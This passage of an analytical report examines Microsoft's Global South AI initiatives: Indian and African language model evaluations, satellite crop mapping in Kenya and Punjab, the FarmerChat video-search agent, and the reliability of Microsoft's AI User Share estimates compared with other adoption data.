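Native speakers of Indian languages then compared answers from three models. They preferred Qwen3, a general model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to Sarvam-M, from an Indian company that specialises in Indian languages. Meta's Llama came last.

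The most useful finding is that AI models, which are commonly used to grade other models, agreed little with people about which answers were good. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, the two AI judges' scores had a correlation of only 0.13 with people's, compared with 0.40 with each other's. GPT-4o gave nearly every answer high marks and preferred Sarvam-M. People took off marks for missing information and awkward language that the AI judges overlooked.

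This also weakens one of the results for Chichewa. Zamir and colleagues reported that their larger model performed about as well as GPT-4o, winning 49% of comparisons, but the judge was another OpenAI model. The judge had a correct answer to compare against, which makes judging easier, but a check by Chichewa speakers would be more convincing.

Samiksha has limits too. Its question writers were between 19 and 36, nearly all had been to university, and all used chatbots regularly, so their questions may differ from those of Indians who are older, less educated or living in villages. The people who graded the answers were not doctors, so they could not always tell whether an answer that sounded right was correct.

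Others are also building tests for India. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) covers 16 Indian languages and checks for caste bias, which tests designed in the West usually leave out. *IndicVisionBench* has about 5,000 images with questions in English and ten Indian languages.

Microsoft's remaining language project would add support for several Indian languages to labels on pictures, sound and video. The labels use a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) for attaching a signed record to a file that shows where it came from and whether AI made it. In February, Smith and Crampton described the language support as "forthcoming". It would let more people read the labels, but many genuine photographs have none, and apps often strip the record when people share a file, so the lack of a label doesn't show whether AI made a file.

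### Does better language support raise AI use?

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* says that fewer people use AI in countries where low-resource languages dominate, such as Malawi and Laos, even after adjusting for income and internet access. The evidence comes from *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025), which uses Microsoft's AI User Share, an estimate of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. In 2025 this share was 9.9% in such countries and 21.3% elsewhere.

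Most of that gap has other causes, such as these countries' lower incomes and more limited internet access. When Misra and colleagues gave more weight to comparison countries with similar income, electricity, internet access and age structure, the gap shrank from 11.4 percentage points to 2.1, about 18% of its original size. If the 2.1-point figure is right, removing the language barrier in a country with 10 million working-age people would add about 210,000 users.

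The estimate is quite uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 3.8 points, and two of the three other methods the researchers tried gave intervals that just include zero. After weighting, the comparison group is only as informative as about 21 countries. The adjustment also leaves out education, although people who cannot read will have trouble with a chatbot in any language.

Assigning one language to a whole country is also hard. Misra and colleagues class Benin as a country with a high-resource language and Côte d'Ivoire as one with a low-resource language, although French is the official language of both. They report similar or larger effects with other classifications, which is partly reassuring, but misclassifying countries could still hide a larger effect of language or create a false one.

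Internet access looks like a bigger obstacle than language. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) examines 15 countries where few people are online. Among those who are, 23% use AI, compared with 20% in the other countries. But people who are online in a poor country are more likely than their neighbours to know English or French, so language may become a larger barrier as everyone else gets connected.

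Microsoft's other evidence comes from Asia. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that the share of people using AI had risen by 43% in South Korea and 34% in Japan since the first half of 2025. Models had become much better in Korean and Japanese. On one general-knowledge test, the Japanese-language score of OpenAI's models rose from about 50% with GPT-3.5 to about 80% with GPT-4o. On a harder test, GPT-5 scored slightly higher in Japanese than in English.

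Language may well have contributed, but the new models were better at almost everything, including in English. OpenAI had also added a popular image generator, which people can enjoy in any language. Microsoft itself mentions Japan's national AI policies and the spread of smartphones across Asia as other factors.

In Ireland, where most people speak English, AI User Share rose by 3.8 points in the first quarter of 2026, slightly more than Japan's 3.4. AI's improvement in Japanese cannot explain Ireland's rise. However, Japan's rise was larger in proportion because it started from a lower level.

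Laos is an awkward example for Microsoft. AI use there grew by 31%, nearly as fast as in Japan over the same period, although Lao is a low-resource language. General models may have improved in Lao, or Laotians may be using Thai, which many of them understand. Either way, a country can gain users quickly without first getting its own language project.

### How far $5.5 million goes

LINGUA Africa's $5.5 million equals 0.011% of the $50 billion. At the $10 billion a year Microsoft reported for the Global South, it spends that much about every five hours. The fund amounts to roughly one cent for each speaker of the languages in its 26 projects. The comparison with Microsoft's pledge leaves out the company's spending on its own researchers, and Microsoft is not the fund's only backer.

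But language data costs far less than data centres. If 200 hours of transcribed speech are enough for a useful speech model in one language, 50 languages need 10,000 hours. The $5.5 million would cover $550 per hour of speech, which should be plenty to pay speakers and transcribers, though the projects also have to build and test their tools.

General models will probably become as good in Hindi and Swahili without the language projects, because both languages have a good deal of text and many potential customers. Even in Chichewa, the largest unadapted Gemma model came within four points of the best adapted model on the knowledge test. The models in these comparisons are also old by the standards of late 2026.

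Improvements in general AI models have helped little with Inuktitut, which has little written text. The BLEU score for translating it into English rose only from 10 with GPT-4o to 12 with GPT-5, while Microsoft's small dedicated translator scored 33. Grants can make the most difference for African languages with equally little text, which may include some of the smallest in LINGUA Africa. But these languages also have the fewest speakers, so even excellent results would barely change a country's total number of AI users.

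The fund could easily be larger. It supported about 3% of its applicants, and a fund ten times its size would still be about 0.1% of the $50 billion.

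## What do the farming and food projects do?

Microsoft's farming projects produce information about crops, water and pests. In Kenya, Microsoft and its partners are building a national system to map crops and forecast harvests from satellite images. In the Indian state of Punjab, Microsoft researchers can use radar images to tell with about 80% accuracy whether a rice field was sown in a way that saves water. Another project helps a chatbot answer farmers' questions from a library of videos. Microsoft and its partners do not seem to have published evidence that any of these three projects has raised harvests or incomes, or saved water.

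### Kenya's crop maps

Smith and Crampton presented the Kenyan project as new on 17 February 2026, but Kenya had launched it a week earlier. Kenya Space Agency's *Launch of the CroME Initiative* (2026) describes a two-day event in Nairobi for a project called Crop Measurement and Evaluation. In June the partners held another launch under the name ADAPT-Kenya, according to the East Africa Grain Council (EAGC, 2026). The main partners and planned products are so similar that these are almost certainly the same project.

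Kenya's agriculture ministry leads the work. NASA Harvest, a food-security programme that monitors crops from space, coordinates it with Microsoft's AI for Good Lab. The FAO, the United Nations food agency, is also involved, as is the UN Development Programme's AI Hub, which Italy's industry minister launched in Rome in June 2025 (UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact*, 2026).

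The project is meant to fix a shortage of reliable data. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, said at the February launch that fragmented and inconsistent data were holding back decisions about food, according to ITWeb Africa's *Kenya’s agritech push*. NASA Harvest says most countries in sub-Saharan Africa do not measure crop yields consistently or on time.

A satellite image does not show which crop is growing in a field, so people first have to collect examples on the ground. Catherine Nakalembe, a University of Maryland scientist who helps lead NASA Harvest's work in Africa, found that existing AI could not recognise the crops of western Kenya. Nakalembe put cameras on the helmets of dozens of volunteers, who collected over 5 million images in two weeks (Chandran, 2026, *Western AI Models “Fail Spectacularly” in Farms and Forests Abroad*). Software trained on such images labels the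 crop at each place as maize, beans or cassava. A second model then learns what a known maize field looks like from space over a season and searches for the same pattern elsewhere.

The resulting map gives the area under each crop. To estimate the harvest, analysts multiply that area by a forecast of the yield, which they base on how green the plants are, how much rain has fallen and what similar fields produced in earlier years. Suppose a county has 100,000 hectares of maize with a forecast yield of 1.5 tonnes per hectare. It should harvest 150,000 tonnes. If it normally harvests 200,000, the government has a few months' warning that it will be 50,000 tonnes short. But if some of the fields mapped as maize actually grow other crops and the true area is 80,000 hectares, the shortage will be 80,000 tonnes.

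The grain council's network of trading hubs will check the maps and forecasts against real fields to catch such errors. The council also plans to combine the results with its own service on prices, trade and warehouse stocks, which should help traders and millers decide where to buy.

The government could use the same forecasts to arrange imports or food aid, and insurers could use them to find failed crops. Kenya's agricultural insurance programme has already used NASA data this way. Space in Africa's *NASA Data Aid Food Security Assessments in Kenya* quotes Nakalembe's advice to the programme's managers to look for fields "instead of looking for farmers". The programme used "cropland masks", maps that mark farmland so that forests and towns do not distort the readings. Farmers would mostly benefit indirectly, through quicker payouts or better advice.

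Kenya urgently needed all this in 2026. Xinhua's *Kenyan scientists develop climate-resilient crops to boost food security* (2026) reports that poor rains from March to May caused widespread maize failure in one of the country's main farming regions, and that forecasters then warned of floods from October. A working system might have predicted the maize shortage by midsummer and could now be mapping flood damage. The partners do not seem to have published forecasts for either. The University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers are Helping Kenya Create its Own Agricultural Data Infrastructure* includes a photograph, apparently posted in September, of the partners at a meeting with signed partnership documents, so they were probably still organising themselves.

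### Punjab's rice fields

Smith and Crampton write that the Kenyan project builds on work in Punjab, where groundwater is falling by about 42 centimetres a year. They say this depletion "prompted 150,000 farmers" to adopt water-saving methods. The satellite system only tracks which methods farmers use, and Smith and Crampton do not credit AI with changing anyone's farming.

Even so, the claim about the farmers goes further than the research. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) write in *Machine Learning for Sustainable Rice Production* that The Nature Conservancy, an American environmental charity, trained about 150,000 farmers in these methods, but it was unknown how many went on to use them. The researchers built their system partly because statewide surveys were too expensive.

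Many of the trainees may have changed nothing. Punjab's government recorded 253,328 acres of rice under the main method, or 1.7 acres for each of the 150,000 trainees, while the average field under that method in the study covered 2.7 acres. Some trainees may have used another method, but some of the recorded land must also belong to farmers who never took the training. Falling groundwater does not always persuade farmers to use less water, and in Punjab the electricity for pumping is free. In neighbouring Haryana, a farmer told Deb, Urfels and colleagues (2024), in *Water productivity in direct seeded rice and puddled transplanted rice*, that people in his village kept irrigating their rice heavily although they could see the water table dropping.

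The system looks for two methods of growing rice with less water. Farmers usually raise seedlings separately, transplant them into a flooded field and keep it flooded. With direct seeding, they sow seed straight into the field, which cuts water use by 20 to 40%. With alternate wetting and drying, they let the field dry out between floodings, which saves up to 30% of the water. If farmers do this properly, it need not reduce their harvest.

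Shah and colleagues used radar images from the European satellite Sentinel-1, because radar works through monsoon clouds and responds to water on the ground. Field teams recorded the methods used on 1,283 plots in the 2024 season (the paper rounds this up to about 1,400). The researchers trained models on nine tenths of the plots and tested them on the remaining 130 or so.

The best model identified the sowing method correctly on 80% of the test plots. Two thirds of the plots were transplanted, so labeling every plot "transplanted" would have scored 67%. The gain is modest, and the 80% may slightly overstate the model's accuracy because it is the highest of 11 results on a small test.

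For wetting and drying, the best model scored 74%, against 65% for always giving the more common answer. Shah and colleagues found that this accuracy came mostly from planting dates. Farmers who used the method tended to plant later, and the model had learned to detect late planting. It is very unlikely to have learned the irrigation pattern itself, because the satellite passed every 12 days and farmers watered every 4 to 10 days. If farmers changed their planting dates, the model could go wrong even if they irrigated the same way.

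They then applied the sowing model to 3 million fields and compared the results with government records for each district. The two rankings of districts were fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.69. The acreages matched much less well, differing by an average of about 12,000 acres per district, while the government's total averages only about 11,000 acres across Punjab's 23 districts. Officials can therefore use the system to identify districts that may be behind, but they cannot yet use it to measure how many acres have changed.

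The government's records may be partly to blame. They come from farmers' unchecked claims for a payment of 1,500 rupees an acre, and Shah and colleagues cite a report that 69% of such claims in Haryana were fake. The system could therefore be useful for choosing which farms inspectors visit first, but at 80% accuracy it should not reject claims by itself.

The researchers have published their code and data, but they say the system needs more field checks before anyone relies on it. Neither Microsoft nor The Nature Conservancy seems to have announced that Punjab's government is using it. The charity also works with Mitti Labs, a company that monitors the same methods by satellite across 10 million hectares of India, according to Mexico Business News' *Mitti Labs Expands Climate-Smart Rice Farming*.

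The results from Punjab may also not show how well the software would work in Kenya. Rice covered 87% of Punjab's farmland in the 2022–23 monsoon season, according to an earlier version of the study, *Remote Sensing Reveals Adoption of Sustainable Rice Farming Practices Across Punjab, India* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2025). In western Kenya, the software has to tell several crops apart. The program that draws field boundaries missed 36% of the plots used to check it in Punjab, and it would probably miss more where farms are smaller.

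### A chatbot that searches farming videos

Project Gecko works with individual farmers. It improves FarmerChat, an app from the nonprofit Digital Green. Digital Green began as a Microsoft research project in 2006 (Digital Green's *Our Journey*) and has spent nearly two decades collecting more than 10,000 farming videos in over 40 languages and dialects, many of them featuring local farmers. The videos contain a lot of practical knowledge, but a farmer with a dying crop cannot watch hundreds of them to find the relevant advice.

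Microsoft's Multimodal Critical Thinking Agent does the searching. Microsoft Research's *Project Gecko* (2025) describes its two main parts as a planner and a critic. Suppose a farmer in Nyeri, Kenya, asks in Kikuyu why her bean leaves are turning yellow:

1. Speech-recognition software turns her question into text.
2. The planner breaks the question into smaller ones, such as which diseases turn bean leaves yellow and how to treat them, and chooses tools for each.
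3. The tools search the videos' transcripts and pictures for relevant moments.
4. The system drafts an answer, and the critic checks it against what the tools found. If the answer is weak, the planner tries again.
5. The farmer gets the answer as text and speech, with a video that starts at the useful part.

In an example from Microsoft Research's *Advancing AI to meet needs of the global majority*, a 30-minute video starts playing at 3 minutes 50 seconds, and the farmer watches about two minutes of it. This design is sensible because an answer tied to a video is easier to check than one from a general chatbot, and farmers may trust advice more if they can watch someone like them follow it. The critic is also an AI system, so it is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In the Samiksha study of Indian health questions, AI judges overlooked missing information that people noticed.

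Microsoft Research studied the app with more than 130 farmers in Kenya and India, and reports better answers, easier use and more trust than with general models. It calls the improvements in the Kenyan pilots "measurable" but gives no measurements in either account. The best evidence about crops is a quotation from Lakshmi Devi, a farmer in the Indian state of Bihar, who says she and others are "seeing better results in our fields", but one farmer's account does not show how the others' crops did. The app could well be an improvement on her previous sources of advice, which were neighbours and fertiliser dealers, because dealers have a reason to recommend fertiliser.

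The agent's code is free to download, and the nonprofit Digital Green uses the system. Digital Green is also expanding FarmerChat in Kenya. ICT4D Conference's *AI-Enabled Advisory at Scale* lists a session on this work by the nonprofit's Kenya programme head.

### Do better answers lead to better harvests?

Testing the app's accuracy does not show whether it improves harvests or income. A farmer who gets a correct answer may not be able to afford the recommended spray, or the rains may fail anyway. If all her neighbours also grow more, the local price may fall and leave her no richer.

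A study of 130 farmers would be too small to reliably detect a small gain in harvests from farming advice, even with a proper comparison group. Harvests vary widely between farms for reasons unrelated to advice. If the standard deviation is half the average harvest, which is plausible for small farms that depend on rain, researchers would need over 3,000 farmers to reliably detect a 5% gain. With 130 farmers split into two equal groups, they could reliably detect only gains of about 25% or more.

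Kenya's Tegemeo Institute designed an independent three-year study to test whether weather and market advice sent to farmers' phones helps them produce more and cope with a changing climate. UC Davis gives the cost as $449,255, less than a tenth of the $5.5 million that Smith and Crampton announced for African language projects. Microsoft could easily afford a similar study of FarmerChat. It would need to choose by lottery which villages get the app first, then compare their harvests with those of the villages still waiting for it.

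For water, the most relevant test is an independent trial in the southern Indian states of Telangana and Karnataka. Researchers from UC San Diego, Yale and an Indian college randomly split more than 800 farmers in nine villages into two groups and offered one group about 4,500 rupees an acre, three times Punjab's payment, to use the same methods that Microsoft tracks in Punjab. They planned to run the trial from June to December 2025, according to AEA RCT Registry's *Incentivizing Sustainable Agriculture Using Satellite Technology* (2025). If it works, satellites could make such schemes cheaper to run by reducing inspections, and Microsoft's system would have a clear purpose.

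So far the possible water savings in Punjab are small. The 253,328 acres recorded as direct-seeded are about 3% of the state's rice land. If direct seeding cuts water use on those acres by 20 to 40%, it saves roughly 1% of the water used on all of Punjab's rice. Better maps could help increase these savings, but only if the government uses them to change where it sends trainers and money.

### Who pays when the pilot ends?

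Microsoft has not published what it spends on any of the three projects. In Kenya, it shares the cost with the Gates Foundation, according to NASA Harvest's *Building Scalable Food Security Solutions with Satellite Data and AI*. Kenyan institutions are meant to own and run the system permanently, using open data and software that does not tie them to any one company's platform. This would give Kenya much more control than an ordinary cloud service would.

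But Kenya will also have to pay to run the system. Although Sentinel images are free, somebody has to visit fields every season, retrain the models and employ people who understand them. A draft farm-data policy from Kenya's Ministry of Agriculture and Livestock Development (2026) supports early warning and better-targeted subsidies, so the ministry has a use for the system. The project's public descriptions do not include a budget for running the system after the donors leave.

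Projects like this can lose their donors. *Nine Years with SERVIR* recounts how Nakalembe helped build an earlier Kenya Crop Monitor between 2016 and 2018. SERVIR was a joint programme of NASA and the American aid agency USAID, which the US government closed in 2025. Nakalembe has also said that donors provide too little money for East and southern Africa to benefit from satellite monitoring (Space in Africa's *NASA Harvest*). Food Tank's *Big Data for Food and Climate Resilience in Africa* (2026) offers a more hopeful example. It reports that icipe, a research institute in Kenya, has taken over Digital Earth Africa, a satellite-data platform for the continent. A similar institution could take over the Kenyan project, but it would still need a steady income.

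In Punjab, the most expensive part is the fieldwork, which The Nature Conservancy did as part of its training programme. If the programme ends, there will be no new examples for checking the model. FarmerChat's costs, by contrast, grow with use. Every question takes computing time, and a system that plans, searches and checks its own answer takes more than a simple chatbot. If a question cost one cent and a million farmers each asked two a week, the bill would be about $1 million a year. That would be trivial for Microsoft, but Digital Green would have to raise it every year.

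## Is AI use in the Global South falling further behind?

By Microsoft's estimates, the gap in AI use between the Global North and the Global South is growing in percentage points but has hardly changed in relative terms. From the first half of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, the share of working-age people who use generative AI rose from 22.9% to 28.8% in the North and from 13.1% to 16.2% in the South. This widened the gap from 9.8 to 12.6 points, but use grew by about a quarter in both regions, so people in the North remained about 1.75 times as likely to use AI. Among people with internet access, those in the North are only about 1.3 times as likely to use it by Microsoft's figures, though World Bank research suggests a much larger gap.

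### From Windows computers to whole countries

Microsoft estimates each country's AI User Share by scaling up from data on which AI services people visit on Windows computers. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that it draws on more than 1 billion Windows devices.

The technical paper, *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explains the calculation. Here it is for an invented country with 10 million working-age people:

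1. Microsoft takes the Windows users who share diagnostic data and spent at least 90 minutes on the computer that month. It counts how many visited one of 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, DeepSeek and its own Copilot. In this country, 30% did.
2. If unusually few people share their data, Microsoft mixes the result with the world average. Suppose 40% of users here share data, compared with 50% worldwide, and the world average for visiting AI services is 40%. The country's own figure gets four fifths of the weight: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 40% = 32%.
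3. Microsoft estimates how many people have a computer or tablet. The country has 1.6 million Windows machines, and Windows runs on 80% of its computers and tablets, so it has 2 million in all, or 0.2 per person. Microsoft converts this to a scale that runs from 0.1, for the country with the fewest machines per person, to 1, for the best-equipped tenth of countries. If those two points are 0.02 and 0.92 machines per person, the country scores 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.20 − 0.02) ÷ (0.92 − 0.02) = 0.28.
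4. Multiplying 32% by 0.28 gives 9.0%, the estimated share of people who use AI on a computer.
5. If phones produce 1.5 times as much web traffic as computers, Microsoft assumes that 1.5 times as many people use AI on a phone, which is 13.4%.
6. Some people use both. Microsoft estimates this overlap by multiplying the two shares, which gives 1.2%, and subtracts it from their sum. The country's AI User Share is 9.0 + 13.4 − 1.2 = 21.2%, or about 2.1 million people.

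More than half of this estimate comes from phones, although Microsoft did not observe any.

### Where the estimate can go wrong

Phone use is the biggest weakness in Microsoft's estimate, because many people in poorer countries have only a phone. Microsoft assumes that AI use is split between phones and computers in the same way as web use in general, which is difficult to check, according to the paper. A farmer in Kenya who asks FarmerChat about her beans, or a student who uses only the assistant inside WhatsApp, does not appear in the Windows data. But someone with a cheap phone and a small data allowance may add to the country's web traffic without ever using AI, so the estimate could be too low or too high.

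Two of the adjustments probably make the gap look smaller than it is. The device scale has a minimum of 0.1, so in the example above a country with 0.02 machines per person would score five times its actual figure. Microsoft added the minimum because it thought such countries' results would otherwise be unrealistically low. Mixing in the world average mostly affects parts of Europe, where many users refuse to share data. If people there use AI more than average, as the rest of Microsoft's figures suggest, this lowers the North's figure.

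Microsoft also has too little data to estimate AI use separately for many of the poorest countries. It gives the same figure, 8.71%, to Nigeria, Ghana, Mali, Niger and at least seven other West African countries, and 6.37% to an East African group that includes Ethiopia and Tanzania. These estimates would not show it if Ghana were catching up quickly and Niger were not.

The overlap calculation assumes that people who use AI on a computer are no more likely than others to use it on a phone. According to the paper, the real overlap is probably larger, which makes the final figure slightly too high. In the invented country, if half the people who used AI on a computer also used it on a phone, the result would be 17.9% instead of 21.2%. Someone who tried a chatbot once also appears to count the same as someone who uses one all day.

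Misra and colleagues compared their results with Google searches for "ChatGPT". They write that Sri Lanka, Peru, Nepal, Pakistan and Panama ranked exceptionally high for such searches, and they take this as support for their finding of strong interest in developing countries. The searches are weak support for the estimates themselves. Sri Lanka's AI User Share was only 6.2%, below Bangladesh's, and even among Sri Lankans with internet access it was 12%. Either Sri Lankans search for ChatGPT without using it much, or Microsoft is failing to count many of those who use AI.

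These problems affect estimates of the level of AI use more than estimates of its growth. If Microsoft's figure for a country is always a third too low, the percentage increase from one year to the next will still be about right. But the gap in percentage points will be wrong, because it depends on the levels. A shift from computers to phones would distort the growth estimates too, and Microsoft would see only the part of that shift that showed up in general web traffic.

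### Points or proportions?

The table shows all four sets of figures Microsoft has published for the North and South. The ratio is the North's share divided by the South's.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
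| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The first two rows come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), and the third comes from its May report. Microsoft released the second-quarter figures on 21 September, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). A Thai news report by อินโฟเควสท์ (2026) and a Chinese one, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), give the same shares for the North and South, but the Thai report puts the United Arab Emirates at 73.3% and the Chinese one puts it at 70.1%. The lower number is the UAE's first-quarter figure, so the Chinese report probably repeated an old one.

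Microsoft does not seem to have published third-quarter figures yet. If Microsoft takes as long as it did with the second-quarter figures, they should come out shortly before Christmas.

In February, Smith and Crampton wrote that people in the North used AI at "roughly twice" the rate of people in the South. The latest figures at the time were 24.7% for the North and 14.1% for the South, a ratio of 1.75, so their wording somewhat overstated the gap.

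Microsoft's claim that the divide "continues to widen" is true in percentage points. New Kerala's *Microsoft Urges Action to Close Widening AI Divide* quotes Smith telling the Delhi summit that the divide was "getting worse, not better", and gives adoption growth rates for the second half of 2025 of 1.8 per cent in the North and 1.0 per cent in the South. Those figures are percentage-point increases. The relative growth rates were nearly the same, at 7.9 per cent in the North and 7.6 per cent in the South. Microsoft's own report makes a similar claim, that adoption in the North "grew nearly twice as fast".

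In the first quarter of 2026, the North grew faster by either measure, at 11% compared with 9%. In the second quarter, the South may have grown slightly faster, at 5.2% compared with the North's 4.7%, but the published figures are too rounded to be sure.

Individual countries can also rank differently on the two measures. AI use in the UAE rose by 10.7 points between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, from 59.4% to 70.1%. Cambodia gained only about 1.1 points because it started from 4.6%, but its use grew by 25%, compared with 18% in the UAE.

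For the same reason, the ten countries with the largest gains in points in Microsoft's January report were all high-income, while most of the countries where AI use grew fastest in its May report were not. The May list ranks countries by percentage growth since June 2025. South Korea is first and Japan third, and the list also includes Thailand, Mongolia, Laos, El Salvador, Uzbekistan and Vietnam. None of its 15 countries is in Africa, so the South's average combines fast growth in parts of Asia with slower growth elsewhere.

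### Would a gap in points close by itself?

A growing gap in percentage points is normal when a technology is spreading quickly. Suppose the share of people using AI follows the same path in two countries, rising from 5% to 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 70% in successive years, but one country starts two years later. When the leader is at 20%, the follower is at 5%, a gap of 15 points. Two years later, the leader is at 60% and the follower at 20%, a gap of 40 points. The year after that, the gap narrows to 30 points, although the follower has been two years behind throughout.

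The Global South may be on a path like this, or its AI use may level off much lower because many people cannot afford a connection. A little over a year of data is not enough to tell which.

If the Global South keeps adding AI users at the pace of the past year, it will reach 22.9%, the North's level in early 2025, around October 2028, about three and a half years later. If use grows by a steady percentage instead, the South will reach that level in the first half of 2028, about three years behind the North. Neither estimate is a forecast, but both give a better sense of how far behind the South is than a gap in percentage points does. Either delay would be far shorter than the one for electricity.

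### Most AI users live in the South

The world average for AI use in the second quarter, 18.8%, is about a fifth of the way from the South's figure to the North's, so about a fifth of the world's working-age people must live in what Microsoft calls the North. The other four fifths, despite their lower rate of use, make up about two thirds of the world's AI users.

Microsoft must be counting China as part of the South. China alone has nearly a fifth of the world's working-age people, so counting it in the North would leave almost none of the North's share for the United States, Europe and Japan.

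That makes the South's average very sensitive to China's figure, which is uncertain. Microsoft warns that its data for China are limited, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) repeats the warning. Misra and colleagues give China 15.4% in their main table, which averages data going back to late 2024. They give it 20%, or more than 195 million users, by mid-2025, after DeepSeek released its model that January. China's official internet research centre, CNNIC, counted 515 million generative AI users in June 2025.

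The two counts are not directly comparable, because CNNIC uses surveys and includes people outside the 15 to 64 age group. Surveys would probably give higher figures for rich countries too. But China has almost a quarter of the South's working-age people, so if Microsoft's figure for China were 10 points too low, the South's average would be about 2.3 points too low. Correcting it would cut the latest gap from 12.6 points to 10.3, almost back to its 2025 level.

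Whether the Gulf counts as part of the South matters much less for average AI use than for the $50 billion. อินโฟเควสท์ describes the North as wealthy industrial countries such as the United States, Japan and Israel, and the South as developing countries in most of Africa, Latin America and parts of Asia, so it is unclear which group includes the UAE. But the UAE has so few people that moving it between groups would change the South's average by only about 0.1 points.

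### Comparing people who are online

Many people in the Global South cannot use AI because they have no internet access. Microsoft's May report puts access at 90.1% of people in the North and 65.7% in the South. Dividing AI use in the first quarter of 2026 by these shares suggests that 30.5% of people online in the North used AI, compared with 23.4% in the South. Counting only people online reduces the ratio of North to South use from 1.79 to 1.30, and the gap from 12.1 percentage points to 7.1.

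The same report gives the share of people with basic digital skills as 70.1% in the North and 48.2% in the South. Dividing AI use by those figures instead lowers the ratio to about 1.2. Most of the difference in AI use is therefore associated with older differences in access and skills, though this does not prove that they cause it.

The ratio of 1.3 is probably a little too low. The internet figures are from 2024 and cover people of all ages, while the AI figures are from 2026 and cover only ages 15 to 64. The South has more small children, who are rarely online, and has probably gained more internet users since 2024. If 75% of working-age people in the South and 94% in the North were online in early 2026, the ratio would be 1.4. These percentages are guesses, but the true ones are likely to differ from Microsoft's in the same direction.

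Dividing AI use by internet access can be misleading for individual countries. In the technical paper's full table, Burundi has an AI User Share of 55% among people online, well above Norway's 46%. Burundi does not have its own estimate, so Misra and colleagues divided the East African average of 6.37% by Burundi's very low rate of internet access. The result is almost no evidence of how many people in Burundi use AI. Chad's 51% and Burkina Faso's 48% have the same flaw.

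The comparison of 15 poorly connected countries, where 23% of people online used AI, is more reliable because it leaves out countries without their own estimates. In Pakistan, for example, 10% of all working-age people used AI, compared with 33% of those online. But people who are already online in a country like Pakistan are richer, better educated and more urban than those who are not, so the next people to get a connection may be less interested in AI or less able to use it.

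### What other data show

World Bank researchers have measured AI use through web traffic, which does not depend on Windows. Liu and Wang's *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (2024) used estimates from Semrush, a company that tracks website visits. They found that middle-income countries produced more than half of the traffic to generative AI sites, while low-income countries produced less than 1% of ChatGPT's traffic. The World Bank also lists Semrush as the data source for another of its AI adoption studies.

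In a 2025 update, the World Bank researchers estimated that 24% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT. The share was 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. An internet user in a high-income country was therefore about five times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in a lower-middle-income country such as India. Microsoft's figures imply a ratio of only 1.3.

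Part of the disagreement comes from counting only ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not offer in China. In Microsoft's January report, DeepSeek has 89% of the market in China, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, and Africans use it two to four times as much as people in other regions. Web traffic can also miss people who use an app on their phone. But these may not explain the whole difference, and Microsoft's minimum score for countries with few computers has the opposite effect. So the ratio of 1.3 among people online is much less certain than it looks.

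Traffic data can also be misleading. Misra and colleagues note that the World Bank's ranking put Brunei, Suriname and St Kitts and Nevis at the top, probably because a few heavy users can dominate a very small country's traffic.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025), written by OpenAI staff and outside economists using the company's own user data, found that by May 2025 ChatGPT was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. The gap in usage rates can still widen when poorer countries grow faster. If use rises from 1% to 3% in a poor country and from 20% to 30% in a rich one, use has grown four times as fast in the poor country (200% compared with 50%), and the rich country's rate has fallen from 20 times the poor country's to 10 times. But the gap between them has grown from 19 to 27 percentage points.

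OpenAI's finding differs from Microsoft's on proportional growth, which Microsoft found to be about equal in the North and South. OpenAI's study ends in May 2025 and Microsoft's series begins that year, so AI use in poorer countries may have grown quickly from almost nothing and then slowed down. The studies also group countries differently, and the poorest countries have little weight in Microsoft's average for the South, which includes China and India.

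Anthropic's usage index divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age people, so a country where the two shares are equal scores 1. In September 2025, Singapore scored about 4.6, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Singapore therefore used Claude about 17 times as much per working-age person as India did. In Microsoft's figures for 2025, people in Singapore were only about four times as likely to use AI as people in India.

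The index covers only Claude, which is popular with programmers, but it measures how much people use Claude, while Microsoft measures only whether people use AI. Microsoft counts an Indian student who asks a free chatbot one question a week the same as a banker in Singapore who works with one all day. The gap in the amount of AI use is probably much wider than the gap in the number of users.

The National (2026), citing an AI report, says that 58% of employees worldwide use AI at work at least semi-regularly, compared with more than 80% in India, China, Nigeria, the UAE and Saudi Arabia. These figures seem to contradict all the others. Microsoft estimated that 14% of all working-age people in India and 9% in the region that includes Nigeria used AI in 2025.

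These findings can be partly reconciled, because most workers in India and Nigeria are self-employed or work informally, and a survey of employees leaves them out. If the survey was online, as such surveys usually are, it also left out employees without internet access. Office workers in Lagos may well use AI more than office workers in Berlin, while most other Nigerians do not use it at all. In that case, much of the divide is within countries in the Global South, between people with office jobs and everyone else.

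Microsoft, World Bank and Anthropic data all show that people in richer countries use AI more. In Microsoft's data, the correlation between a country's rank in income per person and its rank in AI use is 0.83. Anthropic found that countries with 1% higher income per person had about 0.7% higher Claude use per person. The data are much less consistent on whether poorer countries are catching up.

### The World Bank's index

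The fifth part of Microsoft's programme is meant to improve this evidence. Microsoft plans to share data from GitHub and its Azure cloud with the World Bank for the Global AI Adoption Index. As of early December 2026, the World Bank does not seem to have published the index or a release date.

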